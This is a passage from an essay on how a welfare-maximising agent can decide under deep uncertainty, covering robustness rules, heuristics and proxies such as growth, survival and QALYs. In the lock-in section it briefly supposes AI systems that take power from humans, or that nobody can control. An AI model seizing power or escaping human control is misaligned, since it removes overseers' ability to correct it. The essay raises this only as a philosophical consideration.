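The foundation's table shows that reasonable rules can recommend different options. In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) trace such disagreements to three choices. An analyst decides what to measure in each scenario (the option's own result, its regret, or only whether it passes a threshold), which scenarios to count, and how to combine the results into one score. For example, maximin uses an option's own results and counts only the worst scenario, while satisficing considers all the scenarios and records whether the option passes or fails in each one.

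Different decision rules often lead to different choices in practice, but not always. One earlier comparison reviewed by McPhail and colleagues tested two measures of regret and two satisficing measures. It found that the choice of measure could significantly change the decision, although the two regret measures tended to give similar results. In another comparison, Lempert and a colleague obtained similar results from maximising expected utility, from a precautionary rule and from a robust approach that used regret. Choices other than the rule also matter. *Solving the robustness puzzle* (Sangiorgio and Castelletti, 2025) examines how the measure of robustness, the scenarios and the search method jointly affect which water plans look robust.

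Practitioners often reply that analysts should use several measures. *How robust is a robust policy?* applies five of them to European energy policy and recommends in particular looking at a policy's average performance separately from the spread of its results. With equal weights, the foundation's mixed plan averages only 0.33 less than the reform, and its results span 8 units instead of 26. Many boards would find that trade attractive. Lempert and his colleagues also say that their method is meant to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs that people can think about, and that it doesn't have to produce a winner.

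This is a good answer for a public agency, whose members have to negotiate anyway. It is less helpful to an agent whose only goal is total welfare. That goal does not determine the value of α in Hurwicz's rule or how much average performance to give up for a smaller spread, so the agent has to get its attitude to uncertainty from somewhere else.

### Thresholds, menus and hidden probabilities

Changing the threshold can change which option looks robust. If the foundation requires a total of at least zero, only the mixed plan passes in all three scenarios. If it requires at least 2, each option passes in two scenarios. If it requires at least 10, the nets pass in scenario 1, the reform passes in scenario 2, and the mixed plan never passes.

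At that last threshold, the result also depends on how the foundation divides up the scenarios. If it split scenario 2 into two slightly different versions, the reform would pass twice and the nets once, although nothing about the world would have changed. Counting scenarios gives each one equal weight, which is hard to distinguish from giving each one equal probability. Mogensen and Thorstad note that three operations researchers who defended an early measure of robustness in 1972 acknowledged this equivalence. The same problem arises with thousands of simulated futures, because the share in which a plan succeeds depends on how the analysts sampled them.

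The objection does not apply when one option passes in every future where any other does, as the mixed plan does at a threshold of zero. In harder cases, practitioners can show which probabilities would favour each option. Robalino and Lempert did this in a 2000 study of climate policy, which used 1,611 simulated futures to compare a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax combined with subsidies for clean technology. The combination did better if serious climate damage and obstacles to the spread of new technology were both at least moderately likely. A government could then choose between the policies without agreeing on exact probabilities, unless its estimates were close to the point where the better option changes.

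Robalino and Lempert measured regret, as analysts at RAND often do. Mogensen and Thorstad object that an option's regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose the foundation considers a fourth option, E, worth 14, 0 and −10 in the three scenarios. E's largest regret is 20, so the foundation would not choose it under minimax regret. However, E raises the best result in scenario 1 from 10 to 14, which raises the reform's largest regret from 8 to 12. The mixed plan's largest regret stays at 11, so the foundation switches from the reform to the mixed plan even though the only change was adding an option it would not choose.

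Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold. They add that a catastrophe is no less catastrophic when every alternative would have been just as bad, but a measure of regret does not reflect this. Lempert and his colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision makers want strategies that will not look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives.

Regret has a further advantage when the goal is total welfare, because events that the agent cannot affect do not change it. Suppose a distant war lowers welfare by 1,000 units in scenario 2, whatever the foundation funds. Every regret in the table stays the same. But scenario 2 is now the worst case for all three options, so maximin selects the reform, which does best there. No option can reach a threshold of zero in that scenario.

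The foundation could remove the war from the calculation by measuring each option against a baseline, but the result then depends on the baseline it chooses. The mixed plan is still best under maximin if the baseline is making no grant. If the foundation already buys nets and measures changes from that policy, the worst change is −8 for the reform, −5 for the mixed plan and zero for continuing to buy nets, so continuing is best under maximin. An existing policy that serves as its own baseline can lose under maximin only to an alternative that improves on it in every scenario.

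### Futures outside the model

No rule can account for a scenario that is missing from the table. Suppose the foundation has missed a fourth scenario, in which local politicians seize the reserve that makes the mixed plan flexible and use it to reward their supporters. In that scenario, the nets are worth 1, the reform 3 and the mixed plan −8. With it included, maximin selects the nets, minimax regret still selects the reform, and each option is worth at least zero in three of the four scenarios.

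Practitioners try to reduce this kind of unawareness by inviting people with different views to suggest futures and strategies, and by using computers to look for combinations of inputs that would overturn their conclusions. After comparing the climate policies, Robalino and Lempert ran such a search across uncertain inputs they had not yet examined. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found no plausible counterexample. Such a search can find combinations that no analyst would have thought of, but it cannot add a cause missing from the model.

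Signposts can help with surprises of that kind if the effects appear early enough. A foundation that monitors clinics may notice nurses leaving even if its model left this out. But it can't wait to see how its grant will affect the population two centuries from now. Flexibility is therefore most useful for effects that the agent can observe in time to reverse, and total welfare also includes many effects that it can't.

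Options that do well in all the known scenarios may also be more likely to avoid disaster in unknown ones. Mogensen and Thorstad mention this idea but are not sure they would endorse it. The idea is plausible for a reserve of money, which is useful in many kinds of trouble, though the example of the seized reserve shows how it can fail. Mogensen and Thorstad also point out that robust decision making has no record of long-run success, because the policies chosen with it have not had time to play out. Existing evaluations mostly examine how people use its tools and what they think of them.

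### What the simulations measure

Testing a plan against thousands of futures requires a way to score the results, and a simulation cannot measure total welfare directly. The modellers have to choose performance measures, which may again be proxies. The level of Lake Mead, for example, matters because people need water and power. A plan could protect the lake by taking farmland out of production, and the harm to farming towns would affect the comparison only if the modellers had included it.

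Robalino and Lempert calculated regret using the discounted output of the world economy, the proxy for welfare that Manski criticises. Their model had thirty uncertain inputs, but they judged policies by this same measure in every future. The result supports combining taxes with subsidies as a robust way to protect output, but this may not be a robust way to promote welfare.

*From optimal to robust climate strategies* (2022) raises a related worry that models that maximise welfare may produce too narrow a range of scenarios, because they explore uncertainty only within the limits of the objective they were given. It therefore compares many emissions pathways on temperature and inequality as well as economic welfare. Lempert and his colleagues likewise recommend testing strategies against different measures of value. Using several measures makes it harder for a plan to look good by neglecting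 something important, but the model still has to be able to calculate each one.

If the foundation's model tracked only measured effects, every scenario in its table would look like scenario 1, and maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule would all choose the nets. Simulating ten thousand more futures would not reveal the problem, because none of them would include nurses leaving the clinics.

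## Following rules and heuristics instead of calculating

An agent that aims to maximise total welfare can follow rules instead of estimating the effects of each decision, if it expects the rules to serve that goal better. The foundation might decide never to hire nurses away from public clinics, and to fund only programmes that have already worked in several countries. It would then deliberately leave many possible effects unexamined.

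### A standard that agents should not calculate

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill answered the objection that nobody has time to work out the effects of an action before acting. He replied that people have had the whole of human history to learn what different kinds of action tend to do. They can rely on "secondary principles", such as those against murder and theft, much as sailors rely on an almanac calculated in advance. They need to consult the greatest-happiness principle only when secondary principles conflict.

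In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick extended the point from calculation to motives, arguing that people need not consciously aim at what makes their actions right. If people produce more happiness when they act out of affection for their friends, utilitarianism recommends affection. Toby Ord's thesis *Beyond Action* starts from this idea and interprets consequentialism as requiring people to use the decision procedure and have the motives that lead to the best outcome.

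In a 1971 paper, Eugene Bales explicitly distinguished the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure. He argued that the difficulty of estimating consequences is therefore no evidence against the criterion, but the distinction does not give agents a decision procedure to use.

Peter Railton added a check on the agent's habits in 1984. His "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to leading the life that does the most good but not to any particular way of making decisions. He may help his wife simply because he loves her. He would try to change if he came to believe that such habits made things worse overall, so the check works only if he can find out when they do.

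R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) divides moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they have absorbed. At the critical level, when they have time to reflect, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and to resolve conflicts between them. People need both levels, although a being with unlimited knowledge would need only the critical one.

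Because its calculations contain errors, an agent has a reason to keep a rule even when breaking it looks better. Suppose that breaking an agreement reduces welfare by 5 units on average, with a standard deviation of 3 between cases, and that the errors in the foundation's estimates have a standard deviation of 10. If the foundation calculates that breaking one agreement would gain 5 units, Smith and Winkler's formula adjusts that estimate to a loss of about 4.2 units. An agent that always applied the formula could do without the rule, but the rule is useful for agents that would forget to apply the formula or that find exceptions most convincing when the exceptions suit them.

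Some utilitarians go further and judge individual acts by the rules themselves. Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, notes that these rule utilitarians generally agree with direct utilitarians, who judge each act by its own consequences, about which rules to adopt. But if someone keeps a promise and this reduces well-being, a rule utilitarian thinks she was right to keep it, while a direct utilitarian thinks a good rule led her to do the wrong thing. Nilekani, in *Second Order Consequentialism*, defends a version of the indirect view in which people should adopt the moral principles whose adoption would have the best consequences in the long run. On either view, people still have to find out which rules have the best consequences.

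### Paralysis and excessive deliberation

*Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) applies this tradition to cluelessness, starting from the claim that most of an option's expected value usually lies in its long-term effects. If so, a person deciding whether to get up early has no idea what most of the relevant effects will be, and it is unclear how she could choose rationally at all. She also will spend years on a decision that should take seconds if she tries to work them out.

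Gathering more evidence makes the second problem worse, and she cannot foresee the long-term effects of gathering it. Precise probabilities don't help much either. Her choice might depend on whether getting up early has one chance in a hundred trillion of averting a catastrophe or one in ten quadrillion, and people cannot tell such probabilities apart.

Thorstad and Mogensen's answer uses Herbert Simon's distinction between substantive rationality, which concerns what to do, and procedural rationality, which concerns how to decide what to do. They think people can often judge a procedure even when they cannot identify the best action. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models that include long-term effects. Someone with $500 should hand the decision to a larger organisation or, failing that, do a quick version of the same research.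 Someone lying in bed should think briefly about the short-term effects and decide.

People follow rules instead of calculating partly because calculating costs money. Suppose a $10,000 study would let a gift do 5% more good. The study is worth $50 million to a donor giving $1 billion, but only $25 to a donor giving $500.

A critic could object that choosing a procedure is itself an action with unforeseeable effects. Thorstad and Mogensen reply that someone can have one of the two kinds of rationality without the other. For example, Frank buys the stock that his evidence favours, but only because mysterious voices tell him to, so he makes the right choice irrationally. Conversely, a man whose family is threatened by a robber might rationally make himself temporarily insane, because threats don't work on someone who cannot respond to them.

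These cases show that a procedure can yield a good action without being a good procedure. But we distrust Frank's voices partly because we know voices are a poor guide to the stock market. An agent that wants more total welfare needs a similar reason to trust its own procedure. Without one, it can defend itself against a charge of irrationality, but it can't say that its procedure serves its goal.

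### When ignoring information improves a prediction

Heuristics are simple rules that use only some of the available information. In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) reject the common view that heuristics save effort at the expense of accuracy. For example, a person using the recognition heuristic who has heard of only one of two tennis players predicts that this player will win, and is right quite often. Karlan (2020) similarly argues that people often reason more accurately with heuristics than they would by trying to apply ideal rules.

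The statistical explanation is that a prediction can go wrong in two ways. Bias is a method's tendency to give answers that are too high or too low. Variance measures how much its answers would change if someone fitted it to a different sample of data. The expected squared error is

irreducible error + bias² + variance,

where the irreducible error comes from noise that no method could predict.

Suppose the foundation wants to predict how much good a project will do in a new district, and the true figure is 5 units. A simple rule takes the average result of similar projects elsewhere. Across different samples of past projects, its predictions have a mean of 6 and a variance of 1. A detailed model with twenty inputs is right on average, but it picks up accidental patterns in the data, so its predictions have a variance of 4. The table leaves out the irreducible error, which is the same for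 both, and assumes that variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data.

| Method | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error | Error with four times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 1 | 1 | 1² + 1 = 2 | 1² + 0.25 = 1.25 |
| Detailed model | 0 | 4 | 0² + 4 = 4 | 0² + 1 = 1 |

The simple rule is better when data are scarce, but the detailed model becomes better once the foundation has more than three times as much data.

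To choose between projects, the foundation only needs to rank them correctly, so bias matters only if it favours one of them. Suppose one project is 1 unit better than another, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. If the simple rule overrates both projects by 1 unit, the bias cancels out, and the foundation picks the better project 76% of the time with the rule, against 64% with the detailed model. If the rule instead overrates the worse project by 1 unit and underrates the better one by 1 unit, the foundation picks the better project only 24% of the time. A rule that ignores the nurses leaving local clinics could easily be biased in this way, because it overrates the programmes that hire the most nurses.

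Thorstad and Mogensen give several reasons why models of the distant future are likely to have large errors. Such models need many variables and many assumptions that the data do not settle, such as how fast people will travel through space. Statisticians normally control bias and variance by testing a model on data that were not used to fit it, but nobody has observed the long-term effects of everyday choices such as getting up early. They conclude that an agent may often lose little by ignoring long-term effects, though they think donors with large resources can probably do better with detailed models.

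The lack of observations is a problem for the simple rule too. If its bias as a guide to total welfare were 3 instead of 1, its error would be 10, far worse than the detailed model's, and no available test would reveal this. DiGiovanni makes a similar objection in a forum post, *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, arguing that the trade-off between bias and variance is irrelevant when the model itself is wrong. "Irrelevant" is slightly too strong, since a wrong model is one source of bias and the formula still holds, but the formula helps an agent choose a method only if the agent has some idea how large the bias is. Showing that a complicated forecast of total welfare is unreliable does not show that a simple one is better than chance.

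### Patterns of action with known tendencies

In *Clues for consequentialists*, Burch-Brown discusses strategies instead of single acts. She uses "strategy" broadly, to cover rules, character traits and the habit of calculating expected value. A strategy need not be conscious or aim at good consequences, so being affectionate to friends counts as one. According to Shiller's summary in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, she claims that people can know something about the typical consequences of types of action even if individual actions have massive and unpredictable ones.

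Repeated choices resemble dice throws, where the average of many throws is easy to predict even though nobody can predict a single one. In an earlier example, an action with a measured advantage of 10 and 10,000 independent unforeseen effects turned out better only about 54% of the time. If an agent makes the same kind of choice 400 times, the measured advantages add up to 4,000, while the unforeseen effects have a combined standard deviation of 2,000, so the strategy as a whole turns out better about 98% of the time.

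*The Unreliability of Foreseeable Consequences* argues, also on statistical grounds, that an act's foreseeable consequences are an extremely poor indicator of how good it is overall. Burch-Brown can accept that we know this little about any single act, because keeping promises can still tend to do good even if we cannot tell how good each kept promise is overall.

Burch-Brown notes the important assumption that the events behave as if they had an underlying probability distribution. This may happen when many small influences are independent or when their connections tend to wash out, but she says it is hard to specify exactly when they do. Shiller gives one reason to expect some washing out. If many events are genuinely matters of chance, an ordinary act may leave the range of possible futures almost unchanged, just as the position of one card before a fair shuffle makes no difference to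 the draw.

Repetition does not wash out an effect that every act of the same type shares. Suppose every grant for nets also has the same unknown effect on welfare through population growth, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20. Repeating the choice 400 times multiplies both this effect and the measured advantage by 400. The strategy then turns out better about 69% of the time, and further repetition barely improves this. If the foundation cannot say that the shared effect has a mean of zero, it is back in one of Greaves's complex cases. Burch-Brown's argument therefore works against Lenman's main concern, the randomness of individual acts, but not against the doubts about population.

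### What a record of success can show

*The Cluelessness Objection*, a page of an online textbook on utilitarianism, presents heuristics as a reply to cluelessness. If saving lives in the near term generally has positive expected value, an agent can save lives without calculating the odds of every outcome. But it is hard to show that saving lives generally does have positive expected value. People can check the recognition heuristic's predictions about tennis against match results. Mill's evidence about murder and theft covers a far longer period, but it is also limited to effects that people have already observed. An agent could test a rule in simulated futures, as analysts test plans in robust decision making, but the results would depend on the modellers' assumptions about later centuries.

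*Empirical ignorance as defeating moral intuitions?* uses this gap to argue against rule consequentialists. In its example, from Derek Parfit, a parent in collapsing wreckage can save a child only by crushing a stranger's toe without consent. Most people think the parent may do it, and rule consequentialists cite such judgements as evidence for their theory. But under their theory, the answer depends on what would happen if a whole society accepted a rule allowing it, and hardly anyone knows that. So people's judgement cannot be based on the facts that would make it true under the theory. The argument is weaker against someone who supports total welfare on more abstract grounds, but it shows that evaluating rules instead of acts does not by itself reduce an agent's ignorance.

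DiGiovanni has examined two arguments for treating a heuristic's record as evidence about its effect on total welfare. One appeals to simplicity. An argument with many steps can fail at any of them, so effects that follow directly from an action are more likely than effects that depend on a long chain of events. He accepts this for each individual effect but denies that the effects of long chains matter little in total. If each extra step halves the probability of an effect but triples the number of possible effects, the effects five steps away together have about five times the weight of those one step away. They could still cancel out, but he sees no reason to assume that they do.

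The other argument is based on past success. Brian Tomasik, a writer on altruism, imagines someone in 1800 trying to do as much good as possible. That person could not have foreseen the next two centuries but might have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection and better institutions would help. This suggests that these are good things to promote now. Holden Karnofsky has similarly observed that obeying common-sense morality often has unexpectedly good results.

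DiGiovanni thinks such cases provide only weak evidence. Over those two centuries, human welfare depended mainly on economic and social forces acting on human biology, but the welfare of all sentient beings over all time may depend on other things. The assessment also depends on the goal. Modern philosophy did well by the standard of human welfare, but someone in 1800 whose goal was to save immortal souls might have called it a disaster. Even judged by welfare, the record looks worse once it includes animals in factory farms.

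### Replies from 2026

Two contributors to the EA Forum's August 2026 competition defended simple methods against these objections. Toby Crisford proposed a prior on which the difference in total welfare between two randomly chosen actions is usually no larger than the range one person might experience, and he applied the same assumption to each mechanism by which an action has effects. If the prior for each mechanism has a mean of 0 and a variance of 25, a trial estimate of 10 for the direct benefit of nets, with an error variance of 1, is corrected to about 9.6. A speculative estimate of minus one million for their distant effects, with a standard deviation of one million, is corrected to almost exactly zero, so the agent can ignore it and act on the trial.

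Crisford defends this prior because it makes good decisions possible. He compares it to betting on the colour of the last ball in a box of 100 after drawing 99 red ones. A gambler who started by treating every combination of colours as equally likely would learn nothing from the draws and give red a probability of one half. The gambler can do better by acting as if simple patterns were more likely, because the draws are useful evidence only under that assumption.

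But that gambler loses nothing by betting on the simpler pattern, because if it is not more likely, he has a 50% chance whatever he bets on. A foundation that cannot compare its options can't assume that a mistaken prior would be harmless. The prior also conflicts with the argument that ordinary actions change who is born, which implies that their total effects often differ enormously.

Michael Dickens replied that people already extrapolate to situations they have not seen. For example, they treat a forecaster's record in geopolitics as evidence about next year, although next year will differ in many ways. He also noted that mathematicians can sense that a conjecture is true before anyone has proved it. DiGiovanni answers, as he does about everyday decisions, that the difference is one of degree but large enough to matter. Forecasters and mathematicians also often find out later whether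 they were right, which improves their judgement. A record of success is therefore good evidence for a rule when the effects resemble those in the record, but weak evidence about most other effects.

### How a rule differs from a proxy

Rules and proxies both spare an agent from estimating total welfare, but they direct its effort differently. A rule against hiring nurses from public clinics limits what the foundation may do, and once the foundation complies, it need do nothing more to satisfy the rule. An agent that pursues a proxy such as deaths averted per dollar always has a reason to look for options that score higher.

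Past experience is a better guide for an agent that follows established rules than for one that maximises a score. People have kept promises in much the same way for thousands of years, so an agent that follows that rule would do roughly what people have done before. An agent that maximises a score is more likely to choose an option nobody has tried, because it keeps searching after it has exhausted the familiar ones.

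The same quantity can be used in a rule or as a proxy to maximise. "Keep your promises" is a rule, but an agent that maximised the number of promises it kept could make thousands of trivial ones. Capping how far an agent pursues a proxy makes the proxy work more like a rule. "Always fund the charity with the highest score" is phrased as a rule, but an agent that follows it is maximising a proxy.

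Rules rarely single out one option. The foundation might find that nets, the ministry reform and the mixed plan all comply with every rule it has adopted, and still have to choose among them. If it chose by counting deaths averted, it would be maximising a proxy within the rules, which would exclude only the harms that someone had thought to forbid. For example, a rule against hiring nurses away from clinics would still allow the foundation to hire away their pharmacists.

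## The intermediate goals that total welfare is said to recommend

Maximising a proxy promotes total welfare only if the two are reliably connected. Defenders of total welfare, and some philosophers and economists with similar goals, have argued that total welfare is reliably connected to economic growth, humanity's survival, years of healthy life, and the knowledge and power of later decision makers. The foundation would make very different grants depending on which of these arguments it accepted.

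### Sustained growth

Cowen thinks a large enough benefit can settle a choice even when the future is uncertain. In his 2019 essay *The Case for the Longer Term*, he also argues that societies should aim above all for sustainable economic growth. Most policies help some people and harm others, which makes them hard to compare. Large differences in wealth are easier to judge, because life in a much richer society is better for almost everyone. Denmark today is a much better place to live than Denmark in 1930. Cowen also holds that future well-being matters as much as present well-being. He concludes that people should choose the policies that lead to much richer societies, within limits set by human rights.

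The argument relies on compounding. Over a century, growth of 2% a year multiplies income by 7.2, while growth of 1% multiplies it by 2.7. Cowen notes that if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had Mexico's standard of living.

Welfare probably grows more slowly than income. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. On that assumption, a century of 2% growth raises well-being about twice as much as a century of 1% growth, although it leaves people 2.7 times as rich as the slower growth would. Cowen accepts that past a comfortable level of income, a utilitarian has only modest reasons to want more growth. His own reasons are stronger because he also values creativity and discovery for their own sake, but an agent that cares only about total welfare can't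 appeal to those values.

Governments publish gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's output, every quarter. Cowen wants a broader measure, "Wealth Plus", that also takes account of leisure and the environment. Schwarz (2019), in *A Review of Stubborn Attachments by Tyler Cowen*, quotes his definition of it as "the total amount of value produced over a certain time period". No statistical office publishes this figure, so in practice an agent would maximise GDP as a proxy for Wealth Plus, which is itself a proxy for welfare.

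Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, accepts that people usually live better in countries with a higher GDP, and that life in a given country usually improves as its GDP rises. He argues that the link is weak when we compare different paths that technology might take from here. The growth rate of real GDP is roughly

*g* = Σ *sᵢ* × *gᵢ*,

where *sᵢ* is the share of spending that goes to good *i* and *gᵢ* is the growth rate of its quantity. A new good that grows more slowly than average therefore lowers measured growth, even if people are delighted to have it.

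Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. If quartets take 20% of spending, GDP growth falls to 4.2%. As food becomes abundant, people spend a growing share of their money on quartets, and GDP growth approaches 1%. They have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and music as well, but their GDP is lower. If the quartets later disappear, GDP stays below the level it would have reached had they never been invented, although people consume exactly what they would have consumed in that case.

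This can't happen if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions at every level of income, but rich people spend a smaller share of their income on food than poor people do. Better statistics on free software or home cooking would fix other faults in GDP, but not this one.

An agent choosing between policies may also be choosing between technology paths, so it cannot rely on comparisons between rich and poor countries. Trammell does not estimate how weak the link between GDP and welfare is, because that would require probabilities for all the technologies people might develop. His examples show that GDP can completely fail to track welfare, but the claim that this happens often is his judgement. GDP is probably a better guide for the foundation, which works in a poor country that would mostly adopt goods already in use elsewhere.

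Cowen says the weakest point of his book is the possibility that progress does not last. Suppose a reform raises growth from 1% to 2% for ten years, which leaves income about 10% higher. If income stays above its old path, every later generation benefits. If it falls back to that path within twenty years, hardly anyone outside the present generation benefits, which removes most of the long-term case for growth. Cowen also admits that he offers little guidance on animals. If total welfare includes theirs, growth that expands factory farming could reduce the total.

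### Humanity's survival

Bostrom argues that anyone who wants to do as much good as possible for everyone should concentrate on avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Far more people could live in the future than are alive now, but only if humanity survives. He calls his rule "maxipok", short for maximising the probability of an OK outcome, which is any outcome without such a catastrophe. Greaves sees a focus on long-term effects as one promising response to cluelessness. An agent that cannot trace most effects of its actions might still be able to tell whether they make an existential catastrophe more or less likely.

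William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against maxipok in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from a research organisation that studies how to improve the long-term future. Their criticism is easiest to see if we write the expected value of the future as

EV = *p* × *v*,

where *p* is the probability of survival and *v* is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, on a scale where 100 is about the best that could realistically happen. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses a survival probability of 0.80 and a *v* of 10 as an illustration, which gives an expected value of 8. Raising *p* to 0.81 adds 0.1. Raising *v* from 10 to 11 adds 0.8, or eight times as much. An agent that followed maxipok would notice only the first of these improvements.

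But if *v* were already 90, raising the probability of survival by one point would add 0.9, slightly more than raising *v* by one point would. So the criticism depends on the view that a surviving civilisation would probably fall far short of what it could achieve.

Maxipok can also recommend a harmful choice. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5% worse for as long as civilisation lasts. If *v* is 100 without the world government, the expected value is 99, compared with 95 if the government is created. Maxipok still recommends creating it, because under maxipok only the change in *p* matters.

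Bostrom's rule would still be right if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best, because then nothing except survival could make much difference. One reason to expect this is that any decent civilisation might gradually discover what is valuable and pursue it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is valuable and not care. They also expect different groups to control different parts of space. If 30% of resources belonged to groups that used them well and the rest produced little of value, the future would be about 30% as valuable as the best possible one.

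A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a January 2026 summary of the paper on the EA Forum, drew the opposite conclusion from this argument. If thousands of groups divide up space, the reader argued, the result will be an average that no one can shift much, so the best anyone can do is make sure humanity survives until then. This seems right if the groups' values vary independently, but an early change that influenced all of them would not average out.

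### Whether a better future is harder to bring about

The eightfold advantage disappears if raising *v* by one point is more than eight times as hard as raising *p* by one point. Forethought guesses that improving the future conditional on survival is 10 to 100 times less tractable than working on survival. People can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic without anyone's permission, whereas rules for governing space or protecting digital minds would need agreement among many governments. Forethought also guesses that this work is 10 to 100 times more neglected, so extra effort would achieve more, and concludes that the two factors roughly cancel. But the ranges are wide enough that, combined with the eightfold advantage, they could make improving *v* anything from 0.8 to 80 times as valuable as working on survival.

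In an online discussion, Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), Mogensen gave a further reason to prefer survival, which is that extinction is permanent, whereas later generations may undo a change in values or institutions. MacAskill answered that some changes may become permanent this century, which he thinks is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he had not thought much about it.

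Others have defended maxipok as a practical rule. Bostrom presented it as a rule of thumb, and another reader of *Against Maxipok* argued that critics should therefore show that people who followed some other rule would do better, not just that maxipok sometimes gives the wrong answer. A third reader pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should shape the future.

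On the other hand, survival may be worth less than the simple formula implies. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a *v* of 19 and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with a *v* of 1 and a 38% risk. The average *v* is 10. But most catastrophes happen in badly run worlds, so if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that their world is badly run. The future they save has an expected *v* of only 1.9, so preventing catastrophes is worth about a fifth of what the average implied.

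Neither *p* nor *v* can be measured in any ordinary sense. Nobody could tell afterwards whether a grant had raised *p* from 0.80 to 0.81. People also disagree about what would count as survival. In Tremlett's discussion, one participant put the risk of extinction this century well below 1%, because he counted AI systems that outlive humanity as survivors. Another did not count such systems, and put the risk at about 90% unless the world stops developing superhuman AI. It is even harder to estimate *v*, because *v* depends on what makes a future good as well as on what will happen.

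### Shaping what becomes permanent

MacAskill and Assadi use the term "lock-in" for a civilisation entering a state that it is extremely unlikely to leave. They describe two ways this could happen. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because they can copy themselves and check the copies against stored originals. Groups that settle other star systems might also be able to hold them against almost any attacker, which would make the first division of space permanent. Forethought therefore recommends postponing irreversible decisions, for example through treaties that expire unless countries renew them, and preventing any single country or company from dominating when such decisions are made.

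The argument from total welfare to this goal is attractive because lock-in would stop effects from fading, and if lock-in happens soon, an agent needs to forecast only a few decades ahead. DiGiovanni considers the argument one of the best answers to unawareness in principle, but he thinks it fails at two points.

DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can say, once all sentient beings count, whether a permanent state in which benevolent humans settle space is better than one in which AI systems that have taken power from humans settle it. The first sounds clearly better, but each description covers a vast number of futures, and other civilisations might use the same resources if nobody from Earth did.

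The other is the agent's control over which state comes about. Nobody has experience of shaping the values of superhuman AI systems, and trying to prevent one kind of lock-in may make another more likely. For example, helping the United States to develop advanced AI first might strengthen liberal democracy, but a race might also produce AI systems that nobody can control. An agent would have to weigh all these side effects before concluding that its efforts were good overall.

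DiGiovanni's objection about control is easier to accept than his objection about comparison. Someone can be unsure how to rank two vast sets of futures and still reasonably judge that a permanent dictatorship devoted to cruelty would be worse than most alternatives. But judging such an extreme case does little to help the foundation decide whether to support a particular treaty. MacAskill and Assadi would extend their priorities to any event in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, and no available method could detect a change that small.

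### Healthy years and life satisfaction

Charity evaluators and governments often set the distant future aside and compare benefits that people will receive within a few years. Few steps link these benefits to total welfare, because good health and satisfaction with life are large parts of well-being. Researchers can measure both, but they need a common scale to compare unlike benefits.

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a weight for the person's health, where 1 means full health and 0 means a state as bad as death. Five years at a weight of 0.6 therefore count as three QALYs. A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is a one-point increase in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year.

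The choice of scale can change which charity looks better. StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression, now spends about $35 on each person it treats, according to a post on the EA Forum. For the $3,000 that Greaves supposes it costs to save one child with bed nets, it could treat about 86 people. Suppose each treatment adds 0.15 QALYs, or raises life satisfaction by two points for a year, and the child would live another 60 healthy years with a satisfaction of 5. (These effects are invented.)

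| Scale | Nets: one child saved | Therapy: 86 people treated |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs | 60 | 13 |
| WELLBYs, if a life at 0 is neutral | 300 | 172 |
| WELLBYs, if a life at 3 is neutral | 120 | 172 |

The last two rows differ because saving a life adds only the satisfaction above the neutral point, the level at which living is no better for a person than not living. The nets do better if the neutral point is below about 2.1, and the therapy does better if it is higher. Surveys can measure how satisfied people are, but where the neutral point lies is partly an ethical question. The value of treating depression does not depend on it in this calculation, because the patients would be alive either way.

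Governments often convert benefits into money instead. US agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, a figure known as the value of a statistical life. It reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of death by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

Measuring welfare in money favours rich people because they can pay more. Manski discusses a review of criminal-justice policy which acknowledges that this kind of analysis would support moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one, because wealthy residents would pay more for protection. Economists often defend such results on the grounds that the people who gain could compensate those who lose. But a calculation of total welfare has to count what people actually receive, so it cannot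 include compensation that nobody pays.

Conversion rates can also fail when people apply them to much larger changes than they were designed for. Forethought multiplies the value of a statistical life by the population of the United States, and concludes that Americans would be willing to pay more than $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all. In Tremlett's discussion, a reader objected that spending per life saved is much higher in air transport than in disease prevention, which suggests that the official value does not reflect what the public wants. Tremlett added that officials designed the value for choosing between much smaller projects.

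The weakest step in estimating total welfare is inferring all other effects (*r*) from the measured benefit (*m*). QALYs and WELLBYs measure only *m*, so an evaluator would have to estimate *r* some other way.

### Knowledge, resources and options

An agent that knows too little to choose well could leave the choice to people who will know more. It could pay for research, save money for later, or avoid irreversible decisions.

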